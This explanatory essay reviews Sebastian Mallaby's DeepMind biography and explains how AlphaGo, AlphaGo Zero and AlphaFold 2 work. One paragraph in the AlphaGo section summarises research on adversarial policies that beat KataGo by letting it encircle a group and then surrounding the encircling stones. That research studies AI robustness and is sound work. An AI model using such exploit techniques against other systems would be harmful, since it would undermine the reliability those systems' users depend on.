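# Sebastian Mallaby on AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DeepMind's choice of science before products

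## Mallaby's book and its central claim

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Demis Hassabis and a history of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory he co-founded. Two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, drew Mallaby to the subject. AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2024.

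Mallaby came to AI from writing about finance. He is a senior fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to write for *The Economist* and *The Washington Post*. His earlier books include *More Money Than God*, on hedge funds, *The Power Law*, on venture capital, and a biography of Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) that he noticed Hassabis at technology conferences while researching the venture capital book. He pitched Hassabis on the biography in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

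Mallaby worked on the book for nearly four years. The American edition came out on 31 March 2026, according to Penguin Random House (2026), about a month after the Chinese one. In December it won the Financial Times and Standard Chartered Business Book of the Year award. Mallaby, who also won in 2016 for his Greenspan biography, is the only author to have won the award twice. The council's announcement, *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year* (2026), calls Hassabis the "then CEO" of Google DeepMind.

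### What the access gave and what it cost

Mallaby said at the launch event, which the council transcribed as *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, that he had interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours before he lost count. They met for a couple of hours at a time, often in an upstairs room of a pub near Hassabis's home in north London. Mallaby also spoke to about a hundred other people. The council's page for the book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), lists three of them: Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later fell out with Hassabis; Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's leading scientist; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now fears for human survival. Mallaby did not interview Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

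Mallaby's sources include DeepMind's 2010 business plan. In *Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), a podcast interview with the physician Eric Topol on Metacast, he described the negotiation and patience it took to get the plan from Hassabis. It extrapolated the growth of computing power and put the arrival of superhuman intelligence at around 2030. It also mentioned agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, long before companies were selling them. Because the plan dates from 2010, it is better evidence of what Hassabis foresaw than anything he could recall fifteen years later.

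Hassabis read the book before publication and could comment on it, but Mallaby was "not promising to change a comma". Mallaby had once offered Greenspan the same terms. Hassabis disliked one chapter, about his long effort to separate DeepMind from Google, but Mallaby says Hassabis is "reasonably happy" with the book as a whole.

Most reviewers valued the access, but several thought Mallaby had given up some distance from his subject to get it. Tom Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, credits the book with "unrivalled insight" into Hassabis's thinking but complains that it uncritically accepts the idea that AI will change everything. The Popular Science Books blog's review, also headed *The Infinity Machine* (2026), calls Mallaby "a huge Demis Hassabis fan" and says his readers would suppose that AlphaFold had perfectly predicted the structure of every protein.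 Mallaby spoke in similar terms at the council, describing a system by which "all of the proteins in nature were unraveled". Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, writing in The Wire, find that his admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". They think the portrait of Altman is less nuanced than that of Hassabis and that the treatment of Suleyman seems prejudged. The sharpest of these reviews, The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), faults Mallaby for never asking whether Hassabis really believes in the superintelligence he promotes. *The Infinity Man*, an essay on the Substack newsletter The Chip Letter, suggests that the cosy pub setting serves to make Hassabis look grounded beside Altman and Elon Musk.

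Readers can easily discount enthusiasm about the future of AI, but the one-sidedness that Mohan and Chain describe is harder to correct for because it affects the account of quarrels that involved Hassabis, including one with Altman, who gave no interview. The book's technical content has been better received. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, corrects several details, including the name of an Oxford institute, but judges most of the book carefully researched.

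### DeepMind's aim and the sale to Google

Hassabis, Suleyman and the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The second step came from a worry that society's hardest problems were growing faster than people's ability to solve them. Barrington's *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)* gives two of the founders' examples, a financial system that had failed in 2008 and a growing population that needed food.

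With that aim, DeepMind had nothing to sell for years. Mallaby told the council's audience that the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel put in two million dollars for half the company, and that Hassabis accepted because nobody else would fund him. When Thiel's partners asked about a product, Hassabis answered that he was working on the biggest invention in human history. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and his research needed more and more computing power.

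Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or about $650 million. Facebook had offered more. Over dinner with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis discussed AI, then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing as a test. Zuckerberg was equally excited by all three, which Hassabis took as a sign that AI would not come first at Facebook. Musk also wanted the company, but he had no large stock of computers. Google had the computers and the cash. Hassabis kept his laboratory in London and, by Knowles's account, was free to pursue more or less whatever he liked.

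Mallaby rejects the common complaint that Britain lost a national champion in the sale. In his view, Hassabis persuaded Californians to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London, and could not have raised that much alone. *Book review*, on the economics blog Digitopoly, also describes another path as difficult to imagine. The LessWrong reviewer is less sure, because OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. But they did so after DeepMind and others had shown that the methods worked, so they are an imperfect guide to what investors would have funded in 2013.

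### How the systems learn

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Programmers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, using a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers until the outputs improve. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these numbers.

Supervised learning uses examples that come with correct answers, so it works only where somebody already has those answers. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs guesses which animal a photograph shows. The training procedure compares the guess with the label and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the same error less likely next time.

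Reinforcement learning trains a program with a signal of success or failure instead of correct answers. The program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. In a conversation with UX Magazine, Mallaby points to an early form of it in video games of the late 1990s, where a player could stroke or slap a creature to shape its behaviour. He also describes how it fails, using the example of Gaia, a simulated natural landscape that DeepMind built around 2017, where agents were given tasks such as picking apples. An agent that never reaches an apple in ten million attempts receives no reward and learns nothing.

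In Canada, deep learning research was centred in Toronto and reinforcement learning research in Edmonton, and the two groups seldom talked to each other. Vlad Mnih had studied in both cities before he joined DeepMind. There, he and his colleagues built a system that played Atari video games. A deep network interpreted the pixels on the screen, and reinforcement learning developed a strategy from the score. Mallaby regards it as the first system to combine the two methods successfully, and as the start of DeepMind's lead.

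### Two meanings of "infinity machine"

In explaining why he wrote the book, Mallaby says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026) that AlphaGo and AlphaFold struck him as two breakthroughs that "pointed to more to come". Both dealt with a vast search space, the set of all possible answers to a problem. The first player in Go can choose among 361 points and the second among 360, so the first three moves can be played in more than 46 million ways, and a protein chain has more conceivable shapes than Go has games. No computer could list all the possibilities in either case, yet both systems found good answers. A machine that could handle so many possibilities in two such different fields might be able to do so in others. Mallaby recalls thinking that the subject was "niche for the moment" but might not stay that way.

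Mallaby told this story in 2026, when everyone could see AI spreading, but the date of his pitch to Hassabis shows that he had committed himself before ChatGPT. It is less clear whether events supported his reasoning. ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI trained it on existing writing and refined it with human feedback, a method with nothing resembling AlphaGo's search through possible moves. AI therefore reached the mainstream within a month of his pitch, but through a different technique from the one that had interested him. He attributes the timing to luck. His forecast looks better over a longer period, because reinforcement learning, which was central to AlphaGo, has since become central to the language models that reason through a problem before answering.

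Mallaby gave UX Magazine another explanation of the title, based on induction, which means drawing general conclusions from examples. Older AI relied on deduction, in which a program applies rules written by people. Mallaby says that Hassabis, as a Cambridge undergraduate, doubted that deduction could be enough, because he spoke ungrammatically all the time and people still understood him. Mallaby gave Topol another argument, about categories. A carving knife and a butter knife look different but belong together because of what they do, while a large dog and a small dog belong together because they can breed. No single rule covers both groupings, and people learn such categories from examples.

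Mallaby also takes the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that logic cannot fully describe thinking. The theorem shows only that if a system of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and has axioms a machine could list, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved within it. It does not address how people recognise a dog, and the case for induction depends on examples like the knives.

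Induction is unreliable when the examples are few. Mallaby says that someone who watches ten New Yorkers in the morning may conclude that human beings always drink coffee then, but that watching a million would reveal the exceptions. Ideally, the number of examples would be infinite. Mallaby uses "infinity machine" here to mean a computer that learns from examples in this way and no longer depends on logical rules.

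The coffee example involves no large search space. The observer has one simple question, whether everybody drinks coffee in the morning, and gets it wrong because he has too little evidence. More observations would correct him. A Go player, by contrast, is missing no facts about the board, and the rules already fix every legal game. He needs a way to find a strong move without going through all the others. In the first sense, "infinity" refers to the number of possible answers to a problem, and in the second to the number of examples from which a machine learns. A problem can have either without the other. The coffee example also shows that induction requires more than a large number of examples, because observing a million New Yorkers would reveal little about breakfast in Beijing.

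Mallaby tends to conflate a large number of possibilities with a large amount of data. In the unSILOed interview he moves from the number of "possible permutations" in Go to a machine that makes sense of a "near infinity of data", but games that no one has played are not data. The two are, however, linked in Go. He explains to UX Magazine that strong players have left too few written records to train a program to the highest level, so the machine plays against itself to generate new games until there is "almost an infinity of data". Those examples help it cope with the number of possible moves. AlphaFold fits this pattern less well because a protein cannot play against itself.

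The second meaning is broader, since it includes ChatGPT and every other system that improves with more data. It therefore better suits the title of a history of modern AI, though it explains less about what set AlphaGo and AlphaFold apart. Drawing on the book, Knowles finds a third, grander meaning, in which the machine would solve the mysteries of physics and take the place in the cosmos that believers once gave to God. Hassabis has encouraged that reading. *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* quotes him telling Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God".

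The book has an introduction, twenty chapters and an epilogue, and no chapter title names AlphaGo or AlphaFold. Mallaby most likely covers AlphaGo in the ninth chapter, "Intuition", which comes between "Get Google", on DeepMind's sale, and "Out of Eden", which covers the founding of OpenAI. He probably covers AlphaFold in the fifteenth, "Fermat for biology", whose title compares protein folding to a theorem that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The five chapters in between include "The agent and the transformer" and "On language and nature", and "RaceGPT" comes two chapters after "Fermat for biology".

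## AlphaGo and the 2016 match against Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess has more complicated rules, but computers mastered it much sooner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eighteen years later, the best Go programs were still no better than strong amateurs.

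### Why Go was harder than chess

There are about 46 million ways to play the first three moves and about 16.7 billion ways to play the first four. The number of positions is even larger. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, and roughly one in a hundred of them is legal. Google DeepMind puts the total at 10^170, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

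Computers mastered chess before Go partly because chess has fewer possible games and partly because its positions are easier to score. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* estimates that a typical chess game, with about 35 possible moves at each of 80 turns, could unfold in 10^123 ways. For Go, with about 250 moves at each of 150 turns, the figure is close to 10^360. Deep Blue won at chess by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that people had written, so it did not need to search to the end of the game. In chess, such a formula can start from the pieces, since a queen is nearly always worth more than a pawn. Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it, and sometimes on a fight that begins fifty moves later. Researchers generally believed that nobody could write a useful formula for Go.

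Go programmers instead had their programs play many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from a position to the end and count how often each side won. Monte Carlo tree search, which combines rollouts with a growing tree of possible moves, brought programs up to strong amateur level. Hassabis told Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that this search had been "a big innovation ten years ago". DeepMind kept tree search and added neural networks.

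### How AlphaGo learned

David Silver, the AlphaGo paper's first author, had founded a video game studio with Hassabis in 1998. According to tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby's book, Silver later studied reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta and helped develop the first programs to reach master level in Go on a small, 9-by-9 board.

AlphaGo's training began with human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network that gives a probability for every legal move in a position. The team trained it on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. In games not used for training, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system, and took three thousandths of a second per position. The team also trained a cruder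 policy for rollouts, which picked the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took just two millionths of a second.

The policy network was trained to predict human moves rather than to win, so the team copied it and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. After a day and more than a million games, it beat the original over 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

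The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. The team first trained it on the human games. But consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised the results of particular games. Its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training examples. This is an example of the shortage of human records that Mallaby described to UX Magazine. The team addressed the shortage by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each, after which the two errors were almost equal.

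### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations before each move. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play down the tree of possible moves. At each step it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest is a bonus for exploration. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point. The constant c, which DeepMind set at 5 for its first match, controls how much the program explores. The bonus is larger for moves with a high P(a), but it shrinks as the search revisits a move, so the average result counts for more.

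The following example, with invented numbers, shows a choice between two moves after 100 simulations.

| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the policy network strongly prefers A. At the end of that line, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with both the value network and a rollout, and takes the mean of the two results. Suppose the mean is −0.8, a probable loss. B's average drops to 0.20 and its sum to 0.62, so the following simulation goes back to A.

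When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers can distort an average more easily than a visit count. In the table, that move is A, even though B has the higher average. The match version searched longer when the two measures disagreed.

The probabilities in the rule come from the policy network that imitates people. AlphaGo played better with this network than with the stronger copy that learned by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The self-play copy helped only indirectly, by producing the games that the value network learned from.

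### The matches

AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they played on the same days.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger player than Fan Hui. He had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan and, tianpan.co reports, expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. But the program had changed since those games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that DeepMind had enlarged both networks and retrained the value network on games that the complete program played against itself. AlphaGo won the March 2016 match in Seoul 4–1.

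Two moves from the match became famous. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in an open area, which professionals would normally consider a mistake. Lee took about twelve minutes to reply. Fan Hui, by then an adviser to DeepMind, said: "It's not a human move." The stone proved valuable over the next hundred moves, and AlphaGo won. In the fourth game, with the match already lost, Lee found a counterattack on move 78 that left AlphaGo playing incoherently, and he won. Taylor (2016) reports in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* that the move quickly became known as the Touch of God.

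Lee apologised after the match for being "so powerless" and retired in 2019, citing unbeatable programs as one reason. Mallaby, who found a wider range of reactions in his interviews, told UX Magazine that some players gave up the game, while others saw a beauty in it that they had missed before. Professionals now train with programs, but spectators still prefer to watch people play. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not celebrate the victory because he had played competitive chess as a boy and knew what losing felt like. Mallaby came to believe that Hassabis feels the same mix of excitement and fear about technology as most people, but more strongly.

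The match suits Mallaby's strengths as a narrator. The publisher's page for *The Infinity Machine* quotes Tom Whipple of The Times praising how Mallaby conveys "the tension, the excitement and the joy" of scientific challenges. But publishers choose which reviews to quote, and a gripping account of a match can still be wrong about why AlphaGo won.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, the layout of the board and the fact that the rules stay the same when a position is rotated or reflected. It started by playing random moves. It used a single network in place of the separate policy and value networks, and it did not use rollouts.

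The main novelty was using search during training. AlphaGo Zero played games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations in every position. The visit counts from this search were usually a better guide to the right move than the network's probabilities, so training adjusted the probabilities to match the counts. It also adjusted the network's estimate of the winner to match the actual result. A better network then produced a better search, which supplied better targets for the next round.

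After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's specialised chips against the older program's 48. In training it rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to favour previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chains of threatened captures that human beginners learn early.

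The score of 100–0 makes human games look more harmful than they were, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design. In tests by Silver and colleagues, a newer type of network layer added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the two networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the new design but started from human games, though it also kept some hand-written features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. The version that beat Lee was rated only 3,739. A program that started from human games could therefore achieve most of the improvement since Seoul, though learning from scratch still produced the best player.

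### Did AlphaGo have intuition?

According to a summary on tianpan.co, Mallaby's chapter on the match centers on a remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had flown to Seoul: "AlphaGo actually does have an intuition." According to the summary, AlphaGo had no feelings of certainty or beauty, but the word "intuition" is justified because AlphaGo's play looked like intuition from outside.

The comparison has some basis in AlphaGo's design. A strong human player can glance at a board, notice a few moves worth considering and sense who is ahead, often without being able to say why. The policy network does something similar when it suggests moves, as does the value network when it estimates who is ahead. Each gives its answer in one pass, without looking ahead, and nobody wrote down the rules it uses. Taylor thought it "seems right to say" that such a system has learned a concept, though he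 saw no close analogy between how networks train and how people learn. AlphaGo also examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, because its networks directed the search to better ones.

But the networks could not have won the match alone. Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 program with parts removed. The policy network without search had an Elo rating of 1,517, well below the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the best commercial program in their tournament. The complete program on one machine reached 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, which was trained to estimate who was winning, and to 2,177 without the rollouts, which played crude games to the end. In that version, the rollouts contributed more to the program's strength than the value network did.

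Move 37 is a poor example of intuition about moves. According to tianpan.co, the odds of a professional choosing it were about 1 in 10,000, a figure derived from human games. AlphaGo's policy network estimates such odds, and under the selection rule a move with that rating gets a thousandth of the bonus given to a move rated at 1 in 10 with the same number of visits. AlphaGo played the move because the simulations that did try it produced results good enough to outweigh its low initial rating. Intuition contributed less directly, through the value network, which evaluated many of the positions those simulations reached.

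Mallaby's best argument for AlphaGo's originality also rests on the value network. It learned from self-play, so it could give high scores to positions that human players would have avoided. One of AlphaGo's creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, called the program's moves "an emergent phenomenon from the training" and said the team had no idea what it would play. That supports the claim that AlphaGo found the move itself, but it is weaker evidence of intuition, since any calculation too long to follow will surprise the people who set it up.

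Observers also credited Lee with intuition. Taylor described his move 78 as a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition", and the Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* puts the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 as well. Given its selection rule, AlphaGo probably coped so badly because it spent few simulations on a reply to which its policy network gave such a low probability. If so, the reliance on human habits that made its search efficient also left it vulnerable to unusual human moves.

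AlphaGo Zero supports Mallaby's reading better than the program that played in Seoul. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete system that beat Fan Hui. The network had learned from the results of millions of searches to judge a position quickly, much as an experienced player no longer has to work out a familiar position. Even so, adding search raised the rating by more than 2,000 points.

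The summary on tianpan.co connects AlphaGo to Hassabis's doctoral research, which found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences. It compares the policy network to memory and self-play to imagination. Tree search is a closer match for imagination because it constructs possible futures during the game, whereas self-play ended before the match and is more like practice.

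Mallaby credits AI with more than intuition when he tells UX Magazine that it has understood moves on the Go board "very deeply". Later work on KataGo, a different superhuman program, counts against this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. The opponent lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then encircles the surrounding stones, which KataGo fails to rescue despite many chances. People can learn the trick and use it against other top programs. The weakness has proved hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a different type of network and found it was still vulnerable. *Beyond the Board* reports that a new attack won 65% of games against a KataGo network specially trained to handle such positions, or 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as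 long.

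## AlphaFold, from Seoul to the Nobel Prize

The Wire highlights a scene from Mallaby's book in which Hassabis, just after celebrating AlphaGo's victory, says on a Seoul street at midnight that protein folding is now within reach. Less than five years later, DeepMind had a program that predicted most structures in a blind test almost as accurately as experiments could. Hassabis was right that the problem was within reach, but AlphaGo's methods did not solve it. John Jumper, who came to lead the work, says in TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025) that the early attempts went in a wrong direction by borrowing reinforcement learning from AlphaGo. He also describes another, humbler start to the project, during a hackathon week when a few DeepMind employees searched Google for "grand challenges in biology" and found protein folding on the list.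 Their work later merged with the other effort.

### Why a protein's shape is hard to find

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds as its amino acids attract and repel one another, and the resulting shape determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and many drugs work by blocking such a pocket.

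In 1961 the American chemist Christian Anfinsen concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone determines a protein's shape, because a protein he had unfolded always folded back in the same way. In principle, a computer could therefore work out the shape from the sequence, which is far easier to measure, but not by trying every possibility. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could take at least 10^47 shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). Three possible positions for each amino acid would give about that number, and would give a chain of 800 some 10^380 shapes, more than the estimated number of Go games. A protein that tried shapes at random would need longer than the age of the universe to fold, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. They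 must follow a much shorter route, which gave chemists reason to hope that a program could find one too.

Until AlphaFold, biologists had to determine most protein structures by experiment, usually with X-ray crystallography. They purified a protein, coaxed it into forming a crystal, fired X-rays at the crystal and reconstructed the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. Any step could fail. Fortune (2020) gives an estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 per protein. Scientists then knew of more than 200 million proteins and had experimental structures for fewer than 200,000.

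### The first AlphaFold and the redesign

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction programs in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Every two years the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined but not yet released, so entrants cannot tune their programs to the answers. Before 2018 the best predictions reached an accuracy of about 40%. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that year with almost 60%, although the field regarded 90% as the threshold for solving the problem. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold's summed score in the hardest category as 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group.

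The first AlphaFold used evolutionary evidence to predict a protein's structure. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related sequences from many species can show which positions lie close together. Researchers usually predicted which pairs touched, but AlphaFold's network predicted how far apart each pair was. A separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances. *How DeepMind Achieved Its Protein Folding Triumph*, a reader's essay with page references to Mallaby's book, likens the change to the move from black-and-white to colour television.

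DeepMind then spent months trying to improve the program and got stuck. Jumper had joined in 2017 with a doctorate in theoretical chemistry and experience of simulating proteins, and DeepMind promoted him to lead the redesign with Hassabis. *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the slides for his Nobel lecture (Jumper, 2024), describes an odd first step in which the team tried to predict structures without any evolutionary evidence. The team wanted to learn how to build physics into a network, and the exercise forced it to give up the system it had spent so long tuning.

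This work led to a network that produced a three-dimensional structure directly. Around October 2018 the team fed it the first AlphaFold's distance predictions. The combination scored about two points below the published system, but it convinced the team that one network could do the whole job. They then rebuilt the evolutionary part as well, training a network to fill in missing pieces of related sequences, and the results improved almost immediately.

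Jumper told Williams (2020), in *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges*, that the first three months of each six-month planning cycle usually brought no improvement and "some despair". By late 2019 the predictions looked so good that the team suspected a mistake. In March 2020 the team published predicted structures for proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19, and a computational biologist replied that one of them was wrong in three ways. For example, a 2006 paper reported that the protein came in groups of four copies, and AlphaFold's model could not form such a group. The team spent a month trying to get a prediction that matched the paper, and failed. The earlier experiment turned out to be sound, but researchers had misinterpreted it, and nearly all of the team's conclusions were right. Jumper told this story in the week of DeepMind's triumph,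 so it flatters the program, but by then CASP had tested AlphaFold independently.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the one it has to fold. It lines them up in a table with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. Suppose that position 12 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one in most species, but the charges are reversed in a few. Opposite charges attract, so the pattern suggests that the two positions touch. The program can also use known structures of similar proteins.

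A network called the Evoformer then works on two tables at once (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). One holds the related sequences, and the other information about every pair of positions. In each of the network's 48 blocks, the sequence table updates the pair table, so mutations that occur together change the estimate of how two positions relate. The pair table in turn affects which parts of the sequences the network weights most heavily. Earlier systems passed information from sequences to pairs only once.

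The Evoformer also compares pairs with one another. If position A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C. Separate guesses about each pair could easily break this rule, and no real object could then match them. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. This design makes consistent answers easier to learn, but it does not strictly enforce the rule.

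The structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and turns them over eight rounds. It ignores the links of the chain as it does this, because otherwise moving one amino acid would drag along all those after it. The program then feeds its results back through the whole network three more times. For some proteins, the network finds the right shape within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the Covid-19 virus, it revised the shape repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth.

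AlphaFold 2 also gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match an experimental one. A score above 70 usually means the backbone, the main line of the chain, is about right. With a score above 90, the side chains that stick out from the backbone are usually right too.

DeepMind trained the network mainly by supervised learning on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. To calculate the main training penalty, the team aligned the predicted and true structures on one amino acid at a time and measured how far the atoms were from their true positions. The team then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and experimental structures. This made the final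 program considerably more accurate.

The Wire's reviewers write that DeepMind's systems folded proteins "without being given the rules of chemistry". That is largely true of AlphaFold 2. It learned to form hydrogen bonds, for example, without being given a formula for them. A conventional physics program tidies up the final structure but does not improve its measured accuracy. The reader's essay goes further, citing Mallaby for the view that understanding biology through the axioms of physics was a dead end. But Jumper and colleagues say their design combines the physical and evolutionary approaches, and the structure module came out of the months spent on physics.

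### The 2020 contest, the database and the prize

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. These figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein for every entrant. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the contest's overall ranking, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 92.1.

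DeepMind published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put its predictions in a free database. The database opened in July 2021 with nearly all human proteins and those of other well-studied species. A year later it held more than 200 million predicted structures, covering almost every protein sequence known at the time. AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein of average length, not counting the search for related sequences.

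The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Baker half of the 2024 chemistry prize "for computational protein design" and Hassabis and Jumper a quarter each "for protein structure prediction" (*They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures*, 2024). Baker had worked on the reverse problem, starting from a desired shape and finding a sequence that would fold into it. In 2003 his group published Top7, a protein with a structure unknown in nature. His laboratory had also been DeepMind's closest competitor in predicting protein structures.

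### What AlphaFold owed to AlphaGo

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) gave a more exact version of Mallaby's reason for pairing the two systems. He looks for problems with a vast number of combinations, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and protein folding both qualify, but meet the last condition differently. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, which made self-play possible. Simulating the physics of a folding protein takes too much computing, so AlphaFold 2 had to learn from structures that people had already measured.

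The programs also arrive at their answers differently. AlphaGo uses tree search, while AlphaFold 2 gradually refines a single structure. DeepMind ran five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score, but that selection came only after the predictions were finished. The closest AlphaFold 2 comes to self-play is training on its own predictions. A Go game has a winner under the rules, whereas the only check on those predicted structures was the network's own confidence score. Jumper told Williams that a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with", though he could trace some ideas from one system to the other.

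The size of the search space therefore explains why brute force fails in both cases, but not how either program succeeded. DeepMind's advantage with AlphaFold was a design that learned more from scarce examples, not a larger supply of data. The program had billions of sequences to draw on but only about 140,000 known structures, and every competitor had the same archive. According to Jumper, an outside group later found that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1% of the structures still beat the first AlphaFold trained on all of them. Those structures came from 50 years of laboratory work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) gives the experimenters due credit and also traces the achievement back to the game.

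The pairing makes more sense as a history of the laboratory. Google DeepMind (2026) says AlphaGo was a sign that it had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. Since the techniques had to change, the match mostly gave Hassabis the confidence to try. Some people also worked on both projects, including David Silver, who led AlphaGo and is an author of the AlphaFold 2 paper. But only two members of the AlphaFold team had a background in biology when Jumper joined it, and he was one of them, so DeepMind could not have relied only on the researchers who had worked on games.

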